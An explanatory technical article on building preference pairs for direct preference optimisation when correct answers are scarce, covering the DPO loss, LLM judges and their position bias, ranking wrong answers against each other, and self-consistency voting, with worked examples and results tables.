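# Building preference pairs for direct preference optimisation when correct answers are scarce

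## How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is now a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists it as one of three typical ingredients of that process. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as the middle stage in training the open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after imitation of good answers and before reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

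The usual ways of making preference pairs rely on a person or program that can recognise a good answer, and on hard problems there may be neither. Several research groups have therefore tried building pairs with very few correct answers or none, and the results are better than one might expect. The way DPO uses a pair helps explain why this could work.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. Its logarithm, the log-probability, is easier to work with because it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

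The plainest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The model learns to imitate. Nothing in this loss marks any answer as bad, and imitation has an obvious weakness: Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model fine-tuned on answers worse than its own gets worse.

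DPO trains a model on bad answers as well as good ones. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). The model being trained, called the student, starts as a copy of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays frozen throughout training and is normally the model produced by SFT.

### The loss and its gradient

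In the older method, developers first trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's comparisons of answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the student to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model linked scores to comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

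Rafailov and colleagues showed that the first stage is unnecessary. For the student that best balances reward against drift, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

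Here $\Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability from the model before DPO, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to the current model, $\pi_\theta$. Subtracting the rejected answer's change from the chosen answer's change and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the margin. The logistic function turns the margin into a probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

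The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to the reference model. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the log-probabilities have to move before the loss flattens out. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\right],$$

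with $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$, the reward implied by the student itself. Training steps go against the gradient. The second bracket therefore pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, though, so the actual movement of either answer can differ from its own push.

The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, is a weight. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, approaches 1 when the student's implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and shrinks towards 0 once the order is right by a wide margin, so pairs that the student already ranks correctly have little effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that raises chosen answers and lowers rejected ones without this weight, the model's summaries of Reddit posts broke down into the word "when" repeated.

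On the same summarisation task, GPT-4, acting as evaluator, preferred summaries from the DPO model trained with the weight to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The figure for the best setting of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, was 57%. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### A worked example

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a single pair. Before training, the student and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474.

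Suppose instead that both fell, the chosen answer by 5 and the rejected one by 10. The margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 10)$, which is again 0.5, so the loss is the same. It would also be the same if both had risen, as long as the chosen answer rose by 5 more than the rejected one.

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Chosen answer's probability, relative to the start |
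|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | about 7 times higher |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | about 150 times lower |
| +8 | +3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | about 3,000 times higher |

These models are very different. In the second row, the chosen answer is far less likely than before training, and its lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which is a known way for training to fail. The loss allows this because it constrains only the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about DPO and a similar one about the data.

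A preference label ranks two answers but doesn't measure how good either one is. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a dataset where the chosen answers tend to deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. Making the chosen answers more likely improves a model that usually writes answers worth 5, but it may worsen one that usually writes answers worth 9, even though every label is correct. They estimate that about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train.

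The preference label doesn't require either answer to be good, so two wrong answers can form a valid pair if one is less wrong. The loss doesn't guarantee that the student will improve from training on such a pair. That depends on which way the probabilities of the two answers move and how the training generalises to other answers, which only experiments can determine.

### Whose answers go into the pair

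On-policy answers are samples from the student, and off-policy answers come from other models or from people. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which samples from the student's starting version also count as off-policy once training has changed the student. Under that definition, most DPO data is off-policy after the first training step, because developers usually build the whole dataset in advance.

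A student rarely writes the way another model does. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy answers on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and every starting model gave higher probability to its own answers. Off-policy pairs therefore train the student partly on text it would seldom have produced.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The same procedure with answers from a different model, aya-3B, gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the answers, not their quality. However, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

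### The usual sources of pairs, and where they run out

In the original recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. This works as long as the person can tell which answer is better. Almost anyone can do this for ordinary requests, but technical prompts need specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, used three to five annotators per sample and required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

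Even specialists disagree about which answer is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed only 71.4% of the time. As tasks get harder, good expert data becomes too expensive or impossible to obtain. Geng and colleagues give the examples of synthesising scientific literature at PhD level, where it is too expensive, and formulating a unified theory of physics, where nobody could supply it.

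A cheaper method replaces the person with a judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. In Tülu 3, a typical case, several strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the results. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000.

Judges also work on-policy, scoring answers from the model being trained. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to do research online, has the model attempt each task several times, then pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task. The same method works with any kind of score.

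The case for using models as judges is strong on everyday prompts. In the summarisation study by Rafailov and colleagues, people comparing the DPO model's output with another model's agreed with each other 65% of the time and with GPT-4 67% or 70% of the time, depending on GPT-4's prompt. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement among human annotators, and similar or higher agreement between people and models.

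A model is more likely to misjudge answers to a problem it could not have solved itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's skill at a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task, and Gao and colleagues note that judges often do worse than specially trained verifiers on complex reasoning. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters.

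For mathematics and similar subjects, a third source is the answer key, a list of verified correct answers. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) has the current model write out its reasoning and a final answer several times per question. A program checks whether each final answer exactly matches the key, then pairs responses that match with responses that don't for DPO. The improved model then repeats the cycle. This method needs no judge, and its labels are about as reliable as the key, although faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer.

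This source yields few or no pairs on the questions where the student has most to learn. *HS-STaR* (2025), which builds its pairs in a similar way, sets the number of pairs per question to the number of correct samples or the number of incorrect ones, whichever is smaller. If three of sixteen attempts are correct, the question gives three pairs, but if none are correct it gives no pairs, even if some attempts were partly right. Switching to reinforcement learning does not remove the problem, because rewards from automatic checkers may also be rare, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

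Many tasks also lack a complete checker. Tests can show that a program is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies this situation, in which the available checks can reliably reject some bad answers but cannot certify a good one.

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, address the worst case, where there is no answer key, annotators cost too much, and even the best models cannot answer consistently. They rank wrong answers against each other and choose the less wrong one, which requires some usable signal of how wrong an answer is. Geng and colleagues pair a weak model's answer with a weaker model's, which requires only knowing which model is better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reject the student's own flawed answer and choose a revised version of it. This requires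 a reviser that can improve on the student, and they used a stronger model. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, instead damage good answers to make rejected ones. Their method needs some correct worked solutions, so it suits tasks where these are scarce but available.

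## Ranking wrong answers without an answer key

A developer building a wrong-over-wrong pair has to decide which of two incorrect answers is less wrong without knowing the correct answer. Yao and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. They took ten answers to each question from each of three models (Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), removed the correct ones and compared the rest in pairs.

The experiment used an answer key to remove the correct answers, to simulate a task too hard for anyone to mark. A developer without a key would keep every answer, so some pairs would contain a correct one. This is fine as long as the ranking puts the correct answer first.

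### Four ways to rank two answers

Each method takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. It returns 1 if $y_1$ looks less wrong, −1 if $y_2$ does, and 0 if it can't rank them. Pairs that get 0 are excluded from the training data.

**Answer frequency.** If a model gives the same answer again and again, that answer may be more reliable than one it gives once. With $m$ sampled answers, the frequency of answer $y_i$ is

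$$\text{freq}(y_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The more frequent answer wins. This needs answers that can match exactly, so it is no use for essays or biographies.

**Token probability.** A model may also give higher probability to answers that are closer to the truth. Answers can therefore be ranked by their negative log-likelihood, $\text{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The answer with the lower NLL ranks higher. However, every extra token adds to the NLL, so an answer can rank lower merely because it is longer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, warn of this bias towards short answers when log-probabilities serve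 as scores.

**Pairwise judging.** Here a judge reads the question and both answers, reasons in under 100 words and names the more correct one. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Yao and colleagues asked twice, with the order flipped the second time. Let $J(y_1, y_2)$ be 1 if the judge picks the answer shown first and −1 if it picks the other. The combined verdict is

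$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(y_1, y_2) - J(y_2, y_1)\big].$$

If the judge picks $y_1$ both times, this equals $\tfrac{1}{2}[1 - (-1)] = 1$. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, the result is $\tfrac{1}{2}[1 - 1] = 0$ and the pair drops out.

**Scoring with a margin filter.** The judge can instead grade each answer's correctness with a whole number from 0 to 5. Yao and colleagues put five answers to the same question into each prompt so that the judge could compare them. That was the best batch size they tried, although grading one answer at a time was nearly as accurate. If $d$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$, the verdict is

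$$\text{sgn}(d)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\,|d| > M\,\big],$$

where $\text{sgn}(d)$ is the sign of $d$ and $M$ is a cut-off. The cut-off comes from the distribution of all the score gaps. One version keeps the widest 50% of gaps and a stricter one keeps the widest 10%.

### A worked example

Suppose a question asks for the shortest route between two points in a network. The correct route has length 5. A student gives five wrong answers, each of which is a valid route but too long, and a judge scores them without knowing the correct length.

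| Answer | Length of route | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 0 |

Five answers make ten pairs. Their score gaps are:

| Score gap | Pairs, with the higher-scoring answer first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A–E |
| 3 | A–C, A–D |
| 2 | A–B, B–E |
| 1 | B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E |
| 0 | C–D |

With no filter, the judge gets seven of the ten pairs right. It ties C with D, and it wrongly puts A above B and C above E. Keeping the half with the widest gaps leaves the five pairs that differ by 2 or more, and the judge gets four of them right. Keeping the widest 10% leaves only A over E, which is right.

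Accuracy has risen from 70% to 80% to 100%, but the filters have removed pairs that include B, the best of the five answers. After the 50% filter, B wins one pair and loses another, while A wins four. After the 10% filter, no pairs include B. Ranking by frequency would have produced no pairs, since every answer occurs once.

### How well the rankings matched the truth

To check the rankings, Yao and colleagues used tasks with known answers and a rough measure of how close a wrong answer comes.

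| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Fill three blanks so that a set of facts holds | Share of blanks filled correctly |
| NLGraph | Find the shortest path in a network | How little the path exceeds the shortest, relative to the longest possible |
| Bio Generation | Write a biography of a named person | Share of individual facts that Wikipedia passages support |
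| COM² | Answer multiple-choice commonsense questions | Plausibility score from Vera, a model trained for this purpose |

For NLGraph, the formula is $1 - (w - w_{\text{best}})/(w_{\text{worst}} - w_{\text{best}})$, where $w$ is the length of the proposed path. If the longest possible path in the worked example has length 15, answer B scores $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$ and answer C scores $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$.

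Counting blanks or adding up path lengths ignores the reasoning behind an answer. The fact checker and Vera both make mistakes, so when a judge disagrees with Vera about how to rank two commonsense answers, the judge may be right.

The accuracies below cover all four tasks where the method allows. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer, widest 10% of gaps | 0.474 |
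| Answer frequency, widest 10% | 0.566 |
| Token probability, GPT-4o on its own answers, widest 10% | 0.574 |
| GPT-4o pairwise, one order only | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o pairwise, same verdict in both orders | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o scores, widest 50% | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o scores, widest 10% | 0.709 |

The best method still labels about three pairs in ten the wrong way round. Its accuracy of 0.709 gives more weight to combinations of task and model that produced many wrong answers, and a plain average over the twelve combinations is about 0.645. The longer answer was slightly more likely to be the worse one, so length does not explain the judge's success.

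Yao and colleagues conclude that scoring beats pairwise judging, but much of scoring's lead comes from keeping a smaller share of the pairs. GPT-4o gave the same pairwise verdict in both orders on 59.8% of pairs, so the fair comparison is with scoring that keeps the 50% of pairs with the widest score gaps. In that comparison, pairwise judging gets 0.624 and scoring gets 0.641.

Order flipping raises accuracy by removing the pairs on which the judge was in effect guessing, without improving its verdicts on the rest. When the judge changes its verdict after the flip, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so these pairs contribute an accuracy of exactly 0.5. Mixing the 59.8% of pairs judged consistently, at 0.624 accuracy, with the other 40.2% at 0.5 gives 0.574, close to the 0.562 that GPT-4o scored before filtering.

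For weaker judges, discarding pairs whose verdict changed when the answers were swapped removed most of the data. Llama-3-8B was consistent on 28.6% of pairs and GPT-3.5 on 12.8%. Random choices would be consistent on about half, so position must have decided many of these verdicts. Newer models still have this problem. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on which of two search results was more relevant, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 45% of verdicts, depending on the model. In about three quarters of these reversals, the judge reported confidence above 0.95 both times. Filtering on stated confidence takes less compute, but it therefore can't replace judging each pair in both orders.

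### Judges do worst where a key is most needed

Yao and colleagues found that models that were better at solving a task were also better at ranking wrong answers to it. This is a serious problem for overseeing AI systems on work the supervisor may be unable to do, because developers most need wrong-over-wrong pairs when their available judges can't solve the problem either.

The harder tests added chess puzzles and more demanding network problems, such as assigning as many applicants as possible to jobs they want. The judges' own accuracy was about 20% on the network problems and 46% on the chess puzzles, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. GPT-4o's scores with the 10% filter were very good on the easier tasks but fell to 0.541 on the harder ones.

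Ranking difficulty also depends on how wrong the answers are. On Knowledge Crosswords, when one answer had two blanks right and the other had one, the same filtered scores ranked the pair correctly in 87% of cases. Accuracy was 83% for two right against none, but only 53% for one against none. GPT-4o could recognise an answer that was nearly right, but it was close to guessing when both answers were mostly wrong. A student model facing a problem far beyond its ability will produce mostly pairs of that kind.

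GPT-4o was poor at ranking its own wrong answers too. With the 10% filter, its accuracy averaged 0.69 over the four tasks on Llama-3-8B's answers, 0.72 on GPT-3.5's and 0.52 on its own. Some of this gap is noise, because GPT-4o made so few mistakes on Knowledge Crosswords that its figure there seems to come from about five pairs. Without that task, the averages are 0.66, 0.68 and 0.56, so its accuracy is still clearly lower on its own answers.

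Yao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models are poor critics of their own work. Results from other judges support this only in part. GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro all scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on GPT-4o's biographies and shortest paths, which suggests that those answers were hard to rank. On the commonsense questions, the Gemini models scored 0.82 and 0.73, while GPT-4o scored 0.52. Using a different model as judge seems sensible, but it won't make hard answers easy to rank.

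All these judges date from 2024, and newer models are far more capable. The closest recent evidence comes from grading mathematical proofs, where partial credit shows which answers are less wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed proofs with expert grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

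Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The best model's agreement with the experts was 0.53 when it was given only the problem and the proof, which is the relevant case for a developer without an answer key. Adding a reference solution and marking scheme helped, but every model stayed below 0.70 in the standard tests.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) offer a good explanation in *RefGrader* of why partial credit is so hard to assign. To judge how much progress an unfinished proof has made, a grader has to know whether its approach can be completed and how much work remains, which the grader can't learn by solving the problem another way. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was good at separating correct proofs from incorrect ones but gave weak and partly correct proofs too many points.

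A grader that is too generous can still rank answers correctly, since adding two points to every grade leaves the order unchanged. On one set of competition solutions, Gemini's grades had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human grades but scored only 0.36 on the agreement statistic, so its ordering was evidently better than its grades.

Even so, this kind of correlation overstates how well the judge ranks preference pairs, because it mixes solutions to different problems, while both answers in a pair address the same one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help rank two answers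 to the same prompt.

A more direct test of how well a judge ranks wrong answers would be easy to build. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, split about equally between correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The judge could pick the better of two flawed solutions to the same problem, and its choices could be compared with the expert grades.

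### What the margin filter throws away

Filtering by score gap improves the labels, but it also changes which pairs the student trains on. Most obviously, it removes ties. A scale from 0 to 5 has only six levels, and GPT-4o often gave the same score to answers that differed in quality. With no filter, its measured accuracy was 0.393, well below chance, partly because Yao and colleagues counted a tie as a miss whenever the answers really differed. The jump from 0.393 to 0.709 therefore overstates the filter's benefit to a developer, who would drop the ties anyway. The rise from 0.641 to 0.709 as the filter tightens from 50% to 10% is a better guide to that benefit.

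A finer scoring scale may not help much. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and about two thirds of comparisons ended in a tie. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare tied answers directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% where the real difference was small to 94.1% where it was large. These were general chat answers, so accuracy would probably be lower for two wrong answers to a hard problem. Even so, a developer could reasonably score everything first and then run pairwise comparisons on the ties.

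The filter also favours some questions over others. Because the same cut-off applies to every score gap, a question whose answers all score 0 or 1 contributes no pairs, while one with a nearly correct answer can contribute several. Judging by GPT-4o's results on Knowledge Crosswords, the dropped questions are probably the hard ones. The student then gets cleaner labels, but for problems it could already nearly solve and for answers that are easy to tell apart. Yao and colleagues suspect that missing the finer distinctions also makes the trained student's confidence less reliable.

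Volume is less of a concern, because wrong answers are easy to generate. Ten wrong answers to one question make 45 pairs. Yao and colleagues trained on 4,000 pairs per experiment, and getting that many from a filter that keeps 10% of pairs takes 40,000 candidate pairs.

Developers can also get clearer verdicts by asking narrower questions. Franzone and colleagues had a judge label each legal answer separately for whether it attempted the question, stayed faithful to the supplied documents, was correct and was complete. They then compared pairs of answers on these criteria in order, and preferred the answer that did better on the first criterion where the two differed. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference, and they discarded the rest as ties. When they rebuilt the pairs from other judges' labels, the preference reversed in only 1.2% of them.

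That stability is impressive, although several judges can share the same mistake. The judge also had a reference answer when labelling correctness and completeness. Labelling faithfulness required only the documents, so that part of the method would carry over to tasks without an answer key.

### Letting the samples vote

Answer frequency did poorly as a way to rank wrong answers, yet it works well in a different setting. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, build pairs entirely from votes among the student's own answers. The method, ScPO, works as follows:

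1. The student answers a question $k$ times, usually 8, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. Each response $y$ gets $V(y)$ votes, the number of responses that reach the same final answer.
3. A response with the most votes becomes the chosen answer and one with the fewest becomes the rejected answer, provided that the winner has at least $\tau$ votes.
4. The loss for the pair is multiplied by $w = (V(y_w) - V(y_l))/k$, so decisive votes count for more.

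If eight responses split 5, 2 and 1 between three final answers, a response from the group of five is chosen over the single response, and the pair gets a weight of $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. The loss also includes a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, as in supervised fine-tuning. The cycle then repeats with the improved student.

Two rounds of training on pairs ranked by voting raised Llama-3-8B from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 14.5% to 19.7% on the competition problems in MATH. Similar training with pairs from an answer key reached 64.3% and 20.3%, so voting gave nearly all the benefit without the key. Pairs ranked by a separate reward model gave 50.1% and 18.1%. The reward model put more pairs in the wrong order, whereas voting produced more ties, which have a weight of zero.

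The vote threshold acts much like a margin filter. The table shows the measured effect of making it too strict during one round of training on MATH. The third column is the percentage of chosen answers that were correct minus the percentage of rejected answers that were correct.

| Minimum share of votes | Training pairs | Accuracy gap within pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
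| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Cleaner pairs helped until only 700 were left, when nearly all the improvement disappeared. Prasad and colleagues suspect that this training set was too small and uniform. A developer using the 10% filter on judge scores can expect the same trade-off between cleaner pairs and a larger training set, unless there are plenty of candidates.

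Voting works here because correct answers match each other, while mistakes tend to differ. A large majority is therefore usually right, and most of the useful pairs rank a correct answer above a wrong one without anyone having to label them. When the correct answers are removed, as Yao and colleagues did, the most frequent answer is only the most common mistake. There is no particular reason for it to be closer to the truth than the other mistakes, which fits the 0.566 accuracy of ranking by frequency in their tests.

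This limits ScPO to problems that the student sometimes solves. In the first round on MATH, voting yielded about 600 pairs from the original training questions, compared with 2,700 from the answer key, so Prasad and colleagues added 1,200 pairs from questions that a model had written. When the majority answer is wrong, the method trains the student to repeat the error. Such errors may be harder to spot in later rounds, because the student's answers become more uniform whether or not they are right.

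Voting can still help when an answer key covers only some of the questions. When Prasad and colleagues used the key for the original GSM8K questions and votes for newly written ones, accuracy reached 66.6%, about two percentage points higher than with the key alone.

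## What training on wrong-over-wrong pairs changes

After ranking the wrong answers, Yao and colleagues used them to train Llama-3-8B with DPO, then tested it on new questions from the same task. They ran eight versions of the experiment on each of the four tasks, with 4,000 pairs each time. The wrong answers came either from Llama-3-8B alone or from all three models whose answers they had ranked. The labels came from GPT-4o's consistent pairwise verdicts, its scores with the 50% filter, its scores with the 10% filter, or the measure of closeness to the truth, which gives perfect labels by the study's standard.

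Yao and colleagues report three results for each run. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and a biography counts as correct if Wikipedia supports more than 90% of its facts. Closeness is the average score, from 0 to 1, of the answers that are still wrong. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten groups by the probability the model gave each answer, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

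The table shows each measure before training and its mean over the eight runs afterwards.

| Task | Accuracy | Closeness of wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.555 → 0.587 | 0.466 → 0.523 | 0.235 → 0.222 |
| Biographies | 0.027 → 0.080 | 0.532 → 0.667 | 0.576 → 0.521 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.669 → 0.683 | 0.312 → 0.337 | 0.053 → 0.052 |
| Shortest paths | 0.142 → 0.225 | 0.750 → 0.829 | 0.649 → 0.542 |
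| Average change | +0.045 | +0.074 | −0.044 |

Training only on wrong answers raised the model's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Its remaining mistakes also became less severe. On shortest-path problems, the average excess length of a wrong route fell from 25% to 17% of the maximum possible.

Most of the improvement came from biographies and shortest paths, where the model writes its own answer. Yao and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions leave less room to improve because the model can only move between a few fixed options. The model can also choose the correct option after reasoning badly. In one newly correct answer they show, the trained model wrote that Damon Wayans did not act in *Earth Girls Are Easy*, then picked the option that could be correct only if he had.

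The improvement in calibration is mostly a side effect of higher accuracy. On biographies and shortest paths, the model is usually wrong and usually confident, so its calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy to calibration error gives an average confidence of about 0.60 on biographies both before and after training. On shortest paths, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. One version, trained on Llama-3-8B's own answers with GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts, became noticeably less confident on shortest paths, at about 0.67. This version also had the best calibration overall, with calibration error falling by 0.094 on average.

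### How large the sampling error is

The test sets were small. Yao and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset for testing, which is about 62 questions for most tasks and 38 for shortest paths. If each question counts as one independent observation, the standard error of the original accuracy on Knowledge Crosswords is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.555 \times 0.445}{62}} \approx 0.063.$$

The accuracies average several answers to each question, which reduces the error. The error would be about 0.02 with ten fully independent answers per question, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so it is probably between 0.02 and the error with one answer per question.

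The gains of 3 points on Knowledge Crosswords and 1 point on commonsense questions could easily be luck. The 16-point gain on shortest paths, to an accuracy of 0.303, is harder to attribute to luck, although it comes from the best of eight runs. Accuracy rose in all eight, but they were all compared with the same measurement of the untrained model. If that measurement happened to be low, every gain would be overstated.

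The training procedure adds more uncertainty. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the training settings. They searched 81 combinations of these settings, using validation sets as small as the test sets, and used a single random seed throughout. On shortest paths they also tried four alternatives to DPO without tuning them. SimPO collapsed in all six runs and IPO in four, while ORPO and SPPO made the student worse.

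The method failed on two more datasets. On MedMCQA, which consists of medical multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 0.566 to between 0.548 and 0.565. On the college science problems in SciBench, it went from 0.105 to between 0.068 and 0.108. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that wrong answers in these subjects don't clearly differ in how wrong they are. This is a serious limitation, because hard science problems resemble the tasks for which a developer would lack an answer key much more than shortest-path problems do.

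### Whether better labels give better results

Across all tasks, more accurate rankings hardly helped the student more, though they should have if it was learning from the ranking. The accuracy of the labels had a correlation of 0.002 with the student's gain in accuracy and 0.26 with its gain in closeness.

Averaged over the four tasks, perfect labels and GPT-4o's labels both raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Perfect labels did better on the other measures, improving closeness by 0.084 against 0.071 and calibration by 0.056 against 0.040. On shortest paths, however, perfect labels gave accuracies of 0.182 and 0.226, while GPT-4o's scores with the 10% filter gave 0.292 and 0.303.

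Imperfect labels might do so well for two reasons. First, the perfect labels had no margin filter, so an answer could be chosen over another because its route was just one unit shorter. GPT-4o's filtered pairs were wrong more often, but they had wider gaps in score. Second, GPT-4o read the reasoning in each answer, whereas the perfect labels for this task depended only on the length of the final route.

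A test on a related task fits the second explanation. Yao and colleagues gave the models trained on shortest paths maximum-flow problems, where the task is to find how much can pass through a network at once. Closeness rose from 0.112 to about 0.34 with GPT-4o's labels, but only to 0.151 and 0.202 with perfect labels. Accuracy barely changed in either case. Perhaps the student learned something about working through network problems from GPT-4o's preferences, but learned mostly about paths when the labels came from path lengths.

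Biographies are the exception to the weak link between labels and results. The next table covers the runs that used only Llama-3-8B's own answers.

| Source of labels | Pairs ranked correctly | Closeness after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores, 50% filter | 67.7% | 0.661 | 0.043 |
| GPT-4o pairwise verdicts | 68.9% | 0.670 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o scores, 10% filter | 79.5% | 0.682 | 0.075 |
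| Perfect labels | 100% | 0.695 | 0.108 |

Accuracy and closeness both improve at every step, which is the best evidence in the study that the ranking matters. But a straight line through the four points roughly predicts what would happen with labels chosen by coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy would not improve over the untrained model's 0.027, while closeness would still rise to about 0.65, a gain about 70% as large as the one from perfect labels.

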